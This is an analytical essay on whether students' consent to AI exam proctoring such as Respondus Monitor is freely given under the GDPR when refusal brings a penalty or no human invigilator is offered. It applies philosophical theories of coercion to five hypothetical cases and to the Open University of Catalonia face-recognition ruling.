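# Student Consent to AI Exam Proctoring When Refusal Is Penalised or No Human Invigilator Is Offered

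## AI proctoring and the legal meaning of freely given consent

AI proctoring is software that supervises an exam by automatically checking a student's identity or flagging behaviour, with or without later review by a person. Some universities and online course providers used it well before 2020, and it spread when the pandemic closed exam halls. *From data subjects to data suspects*, by Giannopoulou, Ducato and colleagues, reports a 2021 survey aimed at 38 institutions in the United Kingdom, Italy and the Netherlands. About 13% of educators in the survey had used AI proctoring, though the paper warns that this figure does not generalise. Under the older arrangement, a human invigilator supervises the exam directly, in the room or over live video.

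Students typically first encounter proctoring software through an "I agree" screen, minutes before the first question. One example is Respondus Monitor, a webcam product from the American company Respondus. The student opens the exam and reads in Respondus' *Student Terms of Use*, last updated in January 2026, that the institution requires the software and that "you must agree to these Terms in full". A student who doesn't agree can't use the software, and so can't take an exam that runs only inside it.

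Under the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016), which has applied since 2018, that click counts as consent only if it meets detailed conditions. The condition that causes the most trouble in AI proctoring is that consent must be "freely given", which means the student must have a real choice and be able to refuse or withdraw without detriment. How strictly the law applies depends on what the software does with the student's face.

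### What happens after the click

DMU's student help page, *Student Perspective of Monitor Process*, lists up to eight screens before the exam opens. Students agree to the terms, record a five-second test video, and read the instructor's instructions and some tips. They then photograph themselves and an ID card, turn the computer around to film the room, and sit still while the software tries to detect a face. Instructors can block the exam from starting if no face is detected. TCU's *Enable Respondus Monitor* recommends this setting to teaching staff.

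Respondus states in its *Additional Privacy Information* that it stores the picture of the ID card and does no further analysis of it. Anyone who wants to know whether the card matches the face in the photo therefore has to compare them by eye. Other products do the matching automatically.

During the exam, the software builds a temporary template of the student's facial measurements and uses it to check whether the person in the frame is still the person who started. It therefore does not need a stored portrait from the university's files. According to Respondus, the template is deleted when the exam ends if the student's own computer processed it, and within two days if a server did. Recordings are kept for five years by default, but institutions can shorten this to as little as thirty days.

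The software also collects signs of possible cheating. It records whether the student left the frame, whether a second person appeared, which way the student's face pointed, and keyboard and mouse activity. It can also compare the time a student spent on a question with the times of others. The companion product, LockDown Browser, confines the student to the exam, while the monitoring software tracks what else is running on the machine. The events that University of Iowa's *Respondus Lockdown Browser and Monitor* lists for instructors include a disconnected webcam and an attempt to switch applications. Some are fairly innocent, such as the student turning off the pop-up warnings about face detection.

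At the end, the instructor gets a timeline of these events and an overall score for the risk that the student broke the rules. A person then decides whether the student did. This reviewer does not count as a human invigilator here, because the software monitored the exam. Not every system includes this review. Giannopoulou and colleagues describe tools that can end an exam automatically when they detect an anomaly, although none of the European decisions they reviewed involved such a tool.

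### Which parts are biometric

Most AI proctoring consists of filming and logging. The GDPR defines biometric data as personal data produced by technical processing of bodily or behavioural traits that identifies a person or confirms who they are. A video of a student's face is personal data, but it becomes biometric data only when software measures the face to establish whose it is. The room video, the screen recording and the unanalysed picture of the ID card fall outside the definition, as does plain face detection, which establishes only that a face is in view. Detection was more common than facial recognition when *Good proctor or "Big Brother"?* (2020) surveyed the field. In a Danish case reported by Giannopoulou and colleagues, the authority dismissed a complaint about biometric data because the university's system had no facial recognition and staff checked student IDs at random.

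France's data protection authority, the CNIL, states in its recommendation on remote exams, *Délibération n° 2023-058 du 8 juin 2023* (2023), that automated comparison of a face with an identity document is biometric processing. An invigilator can do the same check by looking at the card during a short video call, without creating a biometric template.

The continuous comparison in Respondus Monitor less obviously confirms identity, since the template need not be linked to a name. A university could argue that it shows only that nobody replaced the student during the exam, but this argument looks weak. To detect a swap, the software has to distinguish one individual from everybody else who might sit down, which is what confirming identity amounts to in an exam. Spain's university rectors seem to have taken the same view when they asked the country's data protection authority about facial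 recognition. The authority's reply, AEPD (2020), records that they framed their question as one about biometric data and described almost exactly this function, in which a facial pattern of whoever starts the exam is used to make sure that nobody replaces them.

Authorities have treated behaviour flags differently. In the decisions that Giannopoulou and colleagues compare, a Dutch judge quickly concluded that flagging involved no biometric data. The Italian authority found that a similar system generated a biometric template and used it both to verify the student's presence and to spot anomalies. The Portuguese authority called the analysis particularly sensitive and found it disproportionate, without deciding what kind of data it involved. Given how biometric data is defined, the Dutch view is much easier to defend for a flag such as "looked away from the screen", which identifies nobody,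 than for one that the software produces by building a face template.

A flag can still harm a student when the software falls outside the biometric category. CNIL recommends against any automatic analysis of candidates' behaviour because the risk of false positives is high and students may concentrate on looking normal instead of on the exam. It is more tolerant of software that detects events in the room, such as another person walking in, if a human checks every alert before the student faces any consequences.

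### The GDPR's conditions for consent

Article 4(11) of the GDPR defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous indication" of a person's wishes, made through a statement or a clear affirmative act. The usual guide to this definition is *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020), published by the European Data Protection Board, the EU's joint data protection body.

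In the Board's reading, consent is not "unambiguous" if a student merely proceeds with a service or accepts general terms as a whole. Proctoring terms do badly by this standard. Respondus tells students that they agree "by using" the product, and the document they accept also contains an arbitration clause and a waiver of class actions. "Informed" means that the student knows at least who is responsible for the data, why it is used, which data the software collects and that they can withdraw consent. "Specific" means that the student has a separate choice for each purpose. Respondus may take random samples of recordings to improve its product and share them, without names, with researchers under contract. If a university relied on consent for that as well as for supervision, it would need to ask for each consent separately.

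Respondus does not present the click as GDPR consent. It gives the performance of a contract as the legal ground for most of its processing, and describes the university as the "controller", the party that decides how the data are used and is responsible for them. An "I agree" button may therefore record only acceptance of a contract, even though a student could reasonably believe that they had been asked for permission.

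Under Article 7, a controller that relies on consent must be able to prove that the person consented. If the request is part of a written declaration that also covers other matters, it must be clearly distinguishable from them. The person must be able to withdraw consent at any time, as easily as they gave it. When judging whether consent is freely given, authorities and courts must take "utmost account" of whether a service is conditional on consent to data processing that is not necessary to provide it.

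Consent is hard to withdraw during an exam. A student who changes their mind partway through formally has the right to have the camera stopped. CNIL considers that asking for consent at the start of an exam is hardly compatible with sitting it, since the exam cannot go ahead unsupervised. In its opt-out clause, Respondus directs students to their institution if they no longer agree, and warns that they may be unable to complete the course. This is much harder than withdrawing with one click, and the Board rejects even a free telephone line during office hours as a way to withdraw consent given online.

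If monitoring is necessary for the exam, the European Data Protection Board reads the GDPR as meaning that consent is normally the wrong legal basis (the ground in law that permits a use of data), and the university should rely on another. If monitoring is not necessary, the rule on conditional services means that making the exam depend on it creates a presumption that consent was not free. Consent is therefore a secure legal basis for ordinary video monitoring only where students can sit the exam whether or not they agree to it.

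Recitals 42 and 43 add the ideas that dominate arguments about students. Recitals are the GDPR's preamble, which explains the binding articles and is not itself binding, but authorities rely on them heavily. Under Recital 42, in the official text reproduced in ISW Legal's *GDPR Recitals*, consent is not free if a person "is unable to refuse or withdraw consent without detriment". The Board counts substantial extra costs and a worse service as detriment, as when an app loses functions once the user withdraws permission for data it never needed. But a shopper who stops sharing preferences and goes back to general discounts has lost only an incentive, and the GDPR permits incentives.

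Universities and students could both use the distinction between suffering a detriment and giving up a convenience. If a student refuses proctoring software at home and has to travel to campus, whether that is a detriment depends on the baseline used to judge if the student is worse off. If every student would have sat the exam on campus anyway, the home exam looks like a convenience. A student who enrolled in a distance course from another city will see the trip to campus as a detriment.

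Under Recital 43, consent is unlikely to be freely given where there is a clear imbalance between the parties, in particular where the controller is a public authority. Many universities are public bodies, and all of them grade the students whose consent they seek. The Board accepts that consent can still be free despite such an imbalance if refusing has no adverse consequences. It gives the example of a public school that asks students whether it may print their photographs in a magazine, which is a genuine choice so long as those who refuse are not denied education or services. Similarly, employees can hardly refuse camera monitoring freely, but they can freely refuse to appear in the background of a film if they get an equivalent desk elsewhere during filming.

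Article 9 prohibits processing biometric data, such as face templates, to identify a person uniquely, unless an exception applies. Explicit consent is one exception, but national law can remove it, as the text in DPO Centre's *Processing of special categories of personal data* shows. "Explicit" describes how the person expresses consent, for instance in a signed statement or by ticking a box beside the words "I consent". Being explicit does not make consent freely given, so a student's explicit consent is still invalid if given under threat of a zero.

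Contract is not on the list of exceptions, so Respondus's stated ground cannot by itself cover a biometric template used to confirm identity. The Board does accept explicit consent for sensitive data that a service needs. In its example, a maker of ski goggles asks short-sighted customers for their prescriptions. The Board considers their consent free because the company also sells goggles in standard strengths to people who would rather not share health data.

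### Given, free and needed

Disputes about proctoring often mix three questions: whether the student consented, whether that consent was free, and whether the university needed consent. A decision can settle one of them and leave the others open.

To consent, a student must make a statement or do something else that clearly signifies agreement to the processing of their data by AI proctoring. A university that relies on enrolment, attendance or the student having switched on the camera will have difficulty showing this, even before anyone considers whether the student was pressured.

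Whether consent is free depends on the student's options, so even a clear "yes" does not settle it. *Consent in Schools*, published by the campaign group Privacy International in December 2026, argues that getting a "yes" from younger pupils does not make their consent valid, and that opting out of education is not a meaningful alternative. This argument is stronger for compulsory schooling than for a degree. Still, a university cannot easily reply that objectors may study elsewhere, because the Board holds that the equivalent service must come from the same controller and that a competitor's offer does not make consent free. Philosophers' accounts of when pressure defeats consent do not always agree with lawyers' accounts.

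Universities often did not need consent, because most of the decisions that Giannopoulou and colleagues reviewed accepted that exam monitoring can rest on public task, the legal basis for processing that is necessary to a task in the public interest. The monitoring must still be necessary and proportionate. Article 9 also requires a separate exception for the face template, so within a single exam a university might not need consent for the webcam but would need explicit consent, or another exception, for the template.

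In an Icelandic case, the authority doubted that consent could be a legal basis, given the relationship between a university and its students. It accepted the university's legitimate interest in honest exams as the basis instead, and ruled against the university on transparency rather than consent. The Portuguese authority rejected consent because students had to agree if they wanted to take the exam. Offering a second way to sit the exam would presumably answer that objection, but it might not answer the Icelandic one, which concerns the relationship itself.

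In the Board's reading, a university must choose its legal basis before it collects any data, and if it relied on consent that proves defective, it may not switch to another basis.

### A penalty for refusing, and no human invigilator

Critics of AI proctoring tend to say that students must agree to the software or fail. This combines two separate conditions, a penalty for refusing (such as a zero, a fee or a semester's delay) and the absence of any exam under a human invigilator. Either can occur alone, but they often occur together, and Privacy International's *Spain bans facial recognition for online exams* describes a complaint against a Spanish university that required its students to undergo remote monitoring.

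A university might offer students who decline the software a supervised exam on campus, but hold it three months later and charge them for the room. These students get a human invigilator but are penalised for refusing the software. Another university might have no invigilators but let objectors submit a dissertation for the same credit, so that refusing puts them at little disadvantage. CNIL lists such formats, including end-of-course dissertations and project presentations, and says that universities should prefer them where possible.

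The GDPR's concern is the penalty for refusal, and its articles on consent do not mention invigilators. The lack of a human-invigilated exam matters because students who refuse AI proctoring then usually have no other way to sit the exam, which is a detriment. CNIL says consent would require both an in-person alternative and no negative consequence for candidates who choose it. Spain's authority also tied student consent to alternatives such as in-person identification, according to Identity Week's *Spanish data protection authority publishes paper on face recognition*.

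A university may also offer an alternative that the student who needs it cannot use. In the Icelandic case, the university offered its buildings to students who lacked facilities at home, but the student who complained could not go because his spouse was a suspected COVID-19 contact. Giannopoulou and colleagues criticise the authority for not investigating more closely whether he had any real way to sit the exam without the proctoring system.

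Fully online universities are the hardest case because they may have no exam hall to offer. CNIL would let them keep their online model if students know when they enrol how the exams work, including the monitoring. It does not say that enrolment amounts to consent. It points universities to public task as the legal basis, or failing that to contract, because consent would require them to offer an in-person exam.

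## When a choice between bad options counts as voluntary

Under the GDPR, consent is valid only if the student can refuse without detriment. The regulation does not explain why a bad alternative should make someone's agreement invalid, or how bad the alternative has to be. Philosophers have argued about both questions since the late 1960s, mostly using examples of robbers, employers and surgeons, and their theories also lead to different conclusions about exams.

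Suppose that a university writes to a student two weeks before a final exam. To sit the exam at home, the student must accept AI proctoring that builds a template of their face and flags their behaviour. The student objects to this and would say no if saying no cost nothing. Here are five versions of what happens if they refuse:

- Version A: the student gets a zero.
- Version B: the student sits the exam the same day, free of charge, in a hall with a human invigilator.
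- Version C: the student sits the exam in person six months later, 300 km away, and pays a 60 euro fee.
- Version D: there is no other exam, as the university told applicants before they enrolled.
- Version E: the student sits the exam at home while a person watches live by webcam, without any automated analysis.

In every version except D, the student enrolled at a campus university that held its exams in a hall and had not mentioned proctoring software. In version D, the university teaches entirely online and has never had an exam hall. *Remote versus on-site proctored exam* describes a real case close to version B, an admission exam for which candidates could freely choose between a remote sitting and one on campus with a human invigilator, although people watched the remote candidates too.

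### Threats, offers and the baseline

Most of the later debate responds to the philosopher Robert Nozick's 1969 article "Coercion". On Nozick's theory, people normally coerce others by threats and not by offers. A threat is a proposal to make someone worse off if they don't comply, while an offer is a proposal to make them better off if they do. Both definitions therefore need a baseline for judging whether someone is worse or better off. In the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Coercion*, Kiener distinguishes the two baselines Nozick used: what people would normally expect to happen, and what morally ought to happen.

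In version B, the choice of baseline makes no difference. Without the software, the student would have sat the exam in a hall, and they can still do so if they refuse it. The home exam is therefore an offer, and a student who accepts it does so voluntarily, even if the trip to campus would have been a nuisance. In version A, the student expected a hall exam but gets a zero for refusing the software, so the university is threatening them. Version C is also a threat, but a milder one, because a student who refuses has to spend money, travel and lose half a year.

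If students had a moral claim to something better all along, the university cannot turn a penalty into a neutral starting point by imposing it every year. After three years of AI proctoring, new students would expect to sit exams under it and to get a zero if they don't, so compared with what they expect, the university no longer threatens them. Nozick's best-known example shows why that comparison is not always the right one. A slave owner who beats a slave every morning promises to skip tomorrow's beating if the slave performs some task. Compared with what normally happens, this is an offer, yet it seems plainly coercive, since the owner should not be beating the slave, or owning anyone, in the first place. When what normally happens differs from what morally should happen, Nozick used the baseline that the recipient prefers, and the slave prefers a life without beatings. The stakes in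 an exam are far lower, but the same reasoning applies.

The preference rule can also help a student who had no such claim. Zimmerman (1981), in *Coercive Wage Offers*, discusses another of Nozick's cases, in which a drug dealer tells a regular customer that they must now do an unpleasant task as well as pay the usual $20 for a dose. The dealer morally ought to supply nothing, but the addict prefers the old arrangement, so Nozick counts the new terms as a threat. A student halfway through a degree could similarly complain about losing the hall exam even if the university never owed them one.

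A university might reply that it is only warning the student, since anyone who misses an exam gets a zero and it is fair to say so in advance. Nozick distinguished warnings from threats. *Coercion* (2026), a course handout about his article, interprets him as saying that people who threaten choose the consequence partly because it makes refusal worse for the other person. A teacher who tells a lazy student that they will fail isn't threatening them, because the teacher would fail them for poor work anyway. *Coercion* adds that critics may find this distinction unstable if the teacher speaks specifically to change the student's behaviour.

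So whether the choice in version A counts as voluntary depends partly on why the university gives a zero for refusal, though the student would probably get the same email whatever the reason. If the university has nobody to supervise a hall and records a zero for every missed exam, its position is close to the teacher's. If it could seat the student in a hall but uses the zero to keep refusals rare, it is making a threat.

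Nozick also required that the victim end up worse off, not merely miss out on something, so someone who says "one more word and I'll turn off my hearing aid" doesn't coerce anyone into silence. By this condition, a zero that lowers the student's average is easier to call a threat than a blank on the transcript, although a blank that delays a degree also leaves the student worse off.

### What the university owes the student

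The political theorist Alan Wertheimer judged coercion by the rights of the person being pressured. Millum and Garnett, in *How Payment for Research Participation Can Be Coercive*, quote his test as he and Franklin Miller stated it in 2008. Coercion invalidates a person's consent only if the other party proposes to violate that person's rights, or not to fulfil an obligation to them, if they refuse. The person must also have no reasonable alternative to accepting. A robber who threatens to kill meets both conditions, since the victim has a right to life and can stay alive only by handing over the money.

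In versions B and E the student has a reasonable alternative, so the university does not coerce them. In version A they clearly have none, so whether the university coerces them depends on what it owes them. It took their fees and enrolled them on the understanding that it would examine them in a hall, which is a fairly strong reason to think it owes them an exam without a face template. The university can answer that it owes students a fair exam but not a choice of how it supervises them.

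There is a good reason to include rights in the definition. As Kiener explains, an employer who threatens to fire someone for refusing sex coerces them, while an employer who threatens to fire someone for not doing their job does not, though the employee would lose the same job either way. Similarly, few people would say a university coerces students by giving a zero for a blank paper. If it is coercive to give the same zero to students who won't let software measure their faces, the difference must lie in what a university may reasonably demand.

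If coercion depends on prior rights, the theory is little help in a dispute about what a university may demand. Zimmerman objects that the real argument would have to be settled before anyone could say whether there had been coercion. A student would first have to show that the university wronged them by insisting on the software, and would then hardly need to add that their consent wasn't voluntary. Data protection law could supply the missing right, but then the philosophical verdict would rest on the law instead of helping to explain it.

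It is unclear whether Version C meets either condition. Only some students could reasonably wait six months. Millum and Garnett point out that a surgeon who charges for an operation does not coerce a patient who has no right to free treatment. By the same reasoning, the 60-euro fee counts towards coercion only if the student has a right to sit the exam for free.

A student may also be wrong about which version they are in. In *Coercion and Undue Inducement in Recruitment*, a lecture on medical research, Wertheimer (2014) mentions patients who join a study run by their own doctor because they wrongly fear they would lose their care if they refused. A university could create the same fear if its regulations offered the hall exam of version B but its email mentioned only the software. It would not have threatened anyone, but it could hardly cite the hall exam as proof that students who had never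 heard of it agreed voluntarily.

### No acceptable alternative

In *The Concept of Voluntariness*, the political philosopher Serena Olsaretti defines a choice as voluntary unless the person makes it because they have no acceptable alternative. The definition does not refer to the other party's conduct. Acceptability is judged by objective well-being, so a student's dislike of the bus ride to an exam hall does not by itself make the hall exam unacceptable.

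Many people who deal with consent professionally take a similar view. Millum and Garnett cite a 2012 survey of research ethics committee members, researchers and others involved in studies on human subjects. About 82% agreed that it is coercion if people take part in a study because an offer of payment leaves them feeling they have no reasonable alternative.

The word "because" in Olsaretti's definition makes voluntariness depend partly on a student's reason for choosing. Suppose two students click "I agree" under version A. One finds the software harmless and would have picked the home exam anyway. The zero plays no part in that decision, so the choice is voluntary. The other clicks only to avoid the zero, so that choice is not voluntary. The university cannot tell from its records which student chose voluntarily, since both clicks look the same.

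The objective standard also makes this theory less favourable to students than it first appears. Kiener reports that Olsaretti uses an objective list of needs to determine what is unacceptable. A zero in one optional course is a setback, but it may not deprive a student of anything they need. A zero that ends a degree or leads to the loss of a residence permit is far more serious. In version C, a student with savings and no deadline could probably accept the distant exam, while a student whose scholarship runs out in July could not.

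Olsaretti also argues that the moral character of an option can affect whether a choice is voluntary. If a student could avoid the software only by submitting a false medical certificate, that option would hardly make their agreement voluntary, even though taking it might not reduce their well-being.

### The patient with one option

Wertheimer argues that people can lack any reasonable alternative without being victims of coercion, though he calls the opposing view attractive. A patient may agree to surgery or chemotherapy only because they would otherwise die, yet we don't say that the surgeon coerced them or lacks valid consent. The patient might be in as much danger as someone facing an armed robber, but the surgeon, unlike the robber, is not proposing to violate their rights.

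The university in version D could use this argument. If the patient's signature is valid consent even though they have only one way to survive, then the student's click is also valid consent even though they have only one way to sit the exam.

According to a text published by Louisiana State University's Law Center, consent to medical care is truly voluntary only when refusing would be reasonable, and informed consent means less the more necessary a treatment is. On this view, voluntariness can still be an issue in an emergency if more than one treatment would be appropriate, because the patient might have chosen another. Exams are usually similar, because a student who objects to the software can accept that somebody has to supervise the exam, and there are other ways to supervise it.

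Olsaretti's theory can also accommodate the surgery case, because she uses voluntariness to decide when people are responsible for their choices. The dying patient could choose non-voluntarily and still give the surgeon permission to operate. But a student who relies on this answer accepts that non-voluntary consent can be valid, so they can no longer argue directly from their lack of options to the conclusion that their consent is void.

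Hawkins and Emanuel (2005), in *Clarifying confusions about coercion*, argue that most ethical worries about coercion in research and clinical care are misidentified. They recommend using the word only when it clearly fits and getting better at naming the real worry. The US federal rules on human research don't help, because they refer to coercion and undue influence without defining either, as Appelbaum, Lidz and Klitzman (2009) point out in *Voluntariness of Consent to Research*. For a student in version C, the best complaint may be that the fee is unfair or the delay excessive, either of which could be true even if nobody coerced them.

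### Who closed the other options

A more promising reply to the surgery case is that it matters why someone has only one option. The surgeon did not cause the appendicitis, whereas the university in version A decided not to offer a hall exam.

Zimmerman keeps what people normally expect as the baseline and concedes that Nozick's slave owner is making an offer. But he argues that an offer can still coerce if the recipient would strongly prefer a different starting point, that starting point is feasible, and the person making the offer actively prevents them from having it. If a factory owner kidnaps a worker, abandons them on an island and the next day offers them a terrible job there as an alternative to starving, the offer is coercive. If a rival factory owner who had no part in the kidnapping reaches the worker first and offers an equally terrible job, the rival exploits the worker but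 does not coerce them.

When a campus university first replaces the hall exam with a zero for students who refuse the software, Zimmerman would presumably see a plain threat. His theory of coercive offers becomes useful later, once students expect the software. If the university closed the hall itself, it is in the kidnapper's position, though the stakes are different. The online university in version D is more like the rival, since it may take advantage of students' lack of alternatives but did not cause it. A campus university whose government had closed all exam halls during a pandemic would also be in the rival's position, at least until the halls could reopen.

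The theory also applies to the common complaint that human invigilators are expensive. For Zimmerman, the cost of a better option counts against its feasibility only if the party making the offer merely fails to provide that option, rather than actively blocking it. A university can therefore cite the expense of hall exams if it never held them, but not if it abolished them.

Zimmerman is less sure how much motives matter. He leans towards thinking that a prosecutor who brings a heavy charge to extract a plea bargain makes a coercive offer, while one who brings it because the evidence supports it does not. This would support a university's claim that its offer was not coercive if it closed its exam hall to save money and only afterwards looked for software. He also has no firm view on cases where someone removes the better option but had the right to do so. Universities normally have the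 right to change the format of their exams, so his theory does not settle version A in its later years.

Others deny that it matters who removed the better options. In an example by the American philosopher Joel Feinberg, which Kiener recounts, a millionaire offers to pay for a child's life-saving treatment if the child's mother has sex with him. Feinberg considers this coercive even though the millionaire caused neither the illness nor the mother's poverty. By that standard, an online university could also coerce its students if losing the exam was bad enough for them. Zimmerman would call both cases exploitation, which can be just as wrong. The surgery case gives Zimmerman some support, because if only the badness of the alternatives mattered, it would be hard to explain why the surgeon's patient consents validly.

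Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp's 1986 book *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* also treats other people's influence as central. In their theory, people act autonomously if they act intentionally, with understanding, and without being controlled by anyone else. Persuasion never controls a person, coercion always does, and manipulation lies in between. Coercion requires a deliberate and credible threat of harm that the person can't resist. An illness isn't a deliberate threat, so the dying patient can consent autonomously. In version A, the threat of a zero would control most students, but perhaps not one who is about to drop the course anyway. Version C would control some students and not others, even at the same university.

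Millum and Garnett argue that even when consent is valid, it is bad for people to be forced to serve purposes they don't share. This happens when a person acts only to avoid something they consider unacceptable, someone else got them to act by helping to remove the other ways of avoiding it, and the two have different reasons. It comes in degrees. A student who clicks "I agree" to avoid a zero may share the university's wish to stop cheating but not its wish to save on invigilators, and the more the decision was about saving money, the stronger the student's complaint. The surgeon's patient has much less to complain about, because both of them want the patient to live.

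### Control by whoever asks for consent

Zimmerman's theory is lenient towards universities that never had a better option to take away. Kiener (2020), in *Consent and Living Organ Donation*, is stricter because he thinks people can also control someone's choice by failing to help. In one of his cases, James agrees to donate part of his lungs to his daughter only because his wife threatens to divorce him and fire him from the family company. The surgeon knows about the threats. The hospital's policy is to declare unwilling donors incompatible without telling the family why, which would end the pressure, but the surgeon does not do this. In a contrasting case, the medical team does all it can to relieve the pressure but fails, and operates after James decides that donating is best for him in the circumstances.

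James's wife pressures him in both cases, but Kiener argues that James consents voluntarily only where the team tried to help. For Kiener, this depends on whether those who receive the consent control the person giving it. They do so if they either threaten the person or keep the person in a predicament when it would be "possible and feasible to help".

If we treat the university as the party that receives the student's consent, version D seems harder for it to defend. An online university has no exam hall, but it has staff and webcams, and it might cost little to supervise a few objectors by live video. If so, the university is keeping those students in a predicament it could easily relieve.

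Kiener's example may not apply to version D. The surgeon ignores an existing hospital policy, so James loses help he could reasonably claim, while the objectors in version D have no such policy to cite. Kiener's argument also assumes that donor surgery is permissible only with voluntary consent. He judges that the team may operate after trying to help, and infers that James's consent must be voluntary. The same inference doesn't work for exams, because a university may have grounds other than consent for monitoring students. Even if monitoring is permissible, it doesn't follow that students agreed to it voluntarily.

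In *Voluntary Consent*, a book-length version of the theory, Kiener holds that voluntary consent requires the absence of illegitimate control by whoever receives it. Voluntariness does not depend on how reluctant the person consenting feels or what options they have. This account shares some of the difficulty with Wertheimer's test, since we still need to know which kinds of pressure a university may legitimately apply.

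The student's click usually accepts a software company's terms, but the pressure to click comes from a third party, the university. Kiener, in *Consenting Under Third-Party Coercion*, argues that the validity of such consent depends on the recipient's conduct and not on the third party's coercion alone. A company that wants to use exam recordings for its own research might therefore say that it never pressured anyone. Bajaj and Tomlin (2023), in *Consenting Under Coercion*, reject the idea that consent given under a third party's coercion can be fully valid. Even on Kiener's view, the company's position looks weak if the company sells the software knowing that universities will make it compulsory.

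### Verdicts on the five versions

None of these philosophers was writing about proctoring software, so the table applies their theories to cases they did not discuss.

| Theory | A: zero | B: free hall exam, same day | C: 300 km, 60 euros, six months | D: no other exam, disclosed | E: live human by webcam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nozick | Coerced, unless the zero is only a warning | Voluntary | Coerced, if the loss is substantial | Not coerced, unless the university owes another exam | Voluntary, if no worse than the hall |
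| Wertheimer | Coerced, if the university owes an exam without the software | Voluntary | Coerced only if the student is owed better and can't reasonably accept this | Not coerced, unless the university owes another exam | Voluntary |
| Olsaretti | Non-voluntary, if a zero is unacceptable and the student agrees for that reason | Voluntary | Depends on the student's circumstances | Non-voluntary at the exam if going without is unacceptable | Voluntary for most students |
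| Zimmerman | Coerced, with some doubt once the software is routine | Voluntary | Coerced, if the loss is large enough | Perhaps exploited, not coerced | Voluntary |
| Faden and Beauchamp | Controlled, if the student can't resist | Voluntary | Depends on whether this student can resist | Probably not controlled | Voluntary |
| Kiener | Involuntary, if another exam was feasible | Voluntary | Involuntary, if a nearer or earlier exam was feasible | Depends on whether live supervision was feasible | Voluntary |

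On every theory, consent is voluntary in version B and can be judged involuntary in version A. The theories disagree about version C mainly because nobody has a precise measure of how bad the alternative must be to make consent involuntary. Zimmerman imagines someone demanding $199 under threat of throwing ink on a $200 blazer, can't decide whether this is coercion, and doubts that the question allows much precision. The 60 euro fee alone probably isn't bad enough to make most students' consent involuntary. The six-month wait is worse, because it can delay later courses or graduation. A university that sets one rule for thousands of students will therefore get voluntary consent from some and not from others, and it can't tell which without asking about their circumstances.

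The table understates the drawbacks of Version E. *Good proctor or "Big Brother"?*, by Simon Coghlan, Tim Miller and Jeannie Paterson, compares remote human supervision to having an invigilator sit beside one student and stare at them throughout the exam. If the system records the video, the invigilator may be able to pause and rewatch it in private, and the student can't check whether this has happened. Live supervision is therefore a good alternative for a student who objects to face templates, but not for one who doesn't want a stranger looking into their bedroom.

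### Disclosure before enrolment

In version D, the university told applicants before they enrolled that software would supervise every exam. It can argue that they could have studied elsewhere, and that it seems unfair to accept a place on those terms and then reject the terms. The Open University of Catalonia has relied on this kind of argument.

The argument has some force because disclosure lets the people who mind most choose another course before they spend any money or time. It also distinguishes version D from version A, in which the university changed the rules for students already enrolled. Zimmerman makes a similar point that a seller's proposal to raise prices is merely unattractive if the buyer can get a better deal elsewhere. An applicant can go elsewhere much more easily than a student in their final year.

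Still, announcing a demand in advance doesn't make it legitimate. If a gang put up a sign saying that it robs everyone who uses a certain road, drivers who took that road would not hand over their money voluntarily, because the gang has no right to rob anyone. Disclosure helps the university only if it has the right to require the software for the exam, which the student disputes.

It also matters whether applicants could have gone elsewhere. Coghlan, Miller and Paterson note that online supervision particularly benefits people who live far away, have limited mobility or look after children. For the same reasons, these people may have few other universities to choose from. If every online university within their reach requires similar software, knowing about it in advance doesn't help them avoid it. The disclosure also has to be specific, because an applicant who reads that the university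 "may use electronic supervision" doesn't learn that it will build a template of their face.

Even after good disclosure, enrolment doesn't count as consent on the day of the exam. A patient who signs a consent form in January can still refuse the operation in June, and the surgeon can't then operate. A contract, however, can bind someone who has changed their mind, so the disclosure argument works better as an argument about fair contract terms. It may show that the university can fairly insist on the software when a student objects, but not that the student now agrees to it.

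### Pressure that a university can justify

Universities might decide they don't need voluntary agreement at all. Coghlan, Miller and Paterson think respect for students' autonomy may require informed consent, and that a very robust standard of consent would let students refuse online proctoring and choose a human invigilator instead. They concede that universities may find this unmanageable, and conclude that in that case students' interests need to be protected in other ways.

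Education already restricts students' freedom in many ways. When universities introduced the plagiarism checker Turnitin, one student critic compared it to coercive drug testing, and many people now consider such objections exaggerated. Most ethicists, including John Stuart Mill, accept that compulsion is sometimes justified to prevent significant harm to others. Cheating harms honest students by devaluing their grades, and it can make them feel they must choose between their integrity and their class rank.

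A university could therefore defend version A as compulsion, without pretending that students agreed, but it would need evidence that the compulsion achieves something. *Effects of Proctoring on Online Intelligence Measurement* reports a meta-analysis of 49 studies of ability tests, in which people scored about a fifth of a standard deviation higher without supervision. The original studies did not check whether the tests measured the same thing under both conditions, so cheating may not explain the whole gap. At best, these results support supervising exams, which a human invigilator could also do.

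Coghlan, Miller and Paterson add that, even when compulsion is justified, universities should restrict students' autonomy as little as possible and tell them clearly what they are being made to do. If a university can afford to offer the hall exam in version B or the live supervision in version E, it will struggle to justify giving a zero to students who object, however serious its problem with cheating.

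## The Open University of Catalonia and the grade of Not presented

In November 2021 the Open University of Catalonia (UOC), which teaches online, told a student by email that registering with its new face recognition tool was essential for sitting the exams. The tool would photograph the student and compare the pictures with the one on their identity document and with images it took during the final exams. The student complained the same day to the Catalan Data Protection Authority (APDCAT), a regional body separate from Spain's national authority. Four more people had complained by May 2022.

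UOC and the authority, APDCAT, agreed that students couldn't freely consent to having their faces scanned. UOC said it had deliberately not relied on consent because of the risk that it would not count as freely given. They disagreed about whether UOC could scan students' faces without consent, and APDCAT ruled that it could not in its *Resolution of sanctioning procedure no. PS 41/2022*.

UOC first used the tool in an exam on 8 January 2022. By 16 May it had used it to examine 31,501 of the 75,024 students enrolled in the first semester. UOC used final exams in only a limited number of courses, so the other 43,523 students had not all refused the tool. The authority gives no figure for those who did.

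### What "Not presented" costs a student

UOC warned students that if they didn't register their face, their final grade would be "Not presented". Under the academic rules of UOC (2025), this grade has no numerical score and doesn't use up one of the four attempts a student has to pass a course. It also seems not to affect the student's average, because UOC calculates the average only from credits the student has earned.

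*Virtualización del proceso de evaluación* (Sorroche Lorente, 2022), a set of UOC training slides, explains that in a course combining coursework with an exam, a student who passes all the coursework but doesn't sit the exam gets "Not presented" for the whole course. Under the 2025 rules, each enrolment allows one attempt per semester, so a student who objects to the proctoring tool would presumably have to enrol again and wait. Students who miss an exam because they are in hospital, or because a close relative has died, can keep their coursework grade and sit the exam the next time UOC offers it. The rules make no similar provision for students who object to the tool. Some of these details may have been different in 2022.

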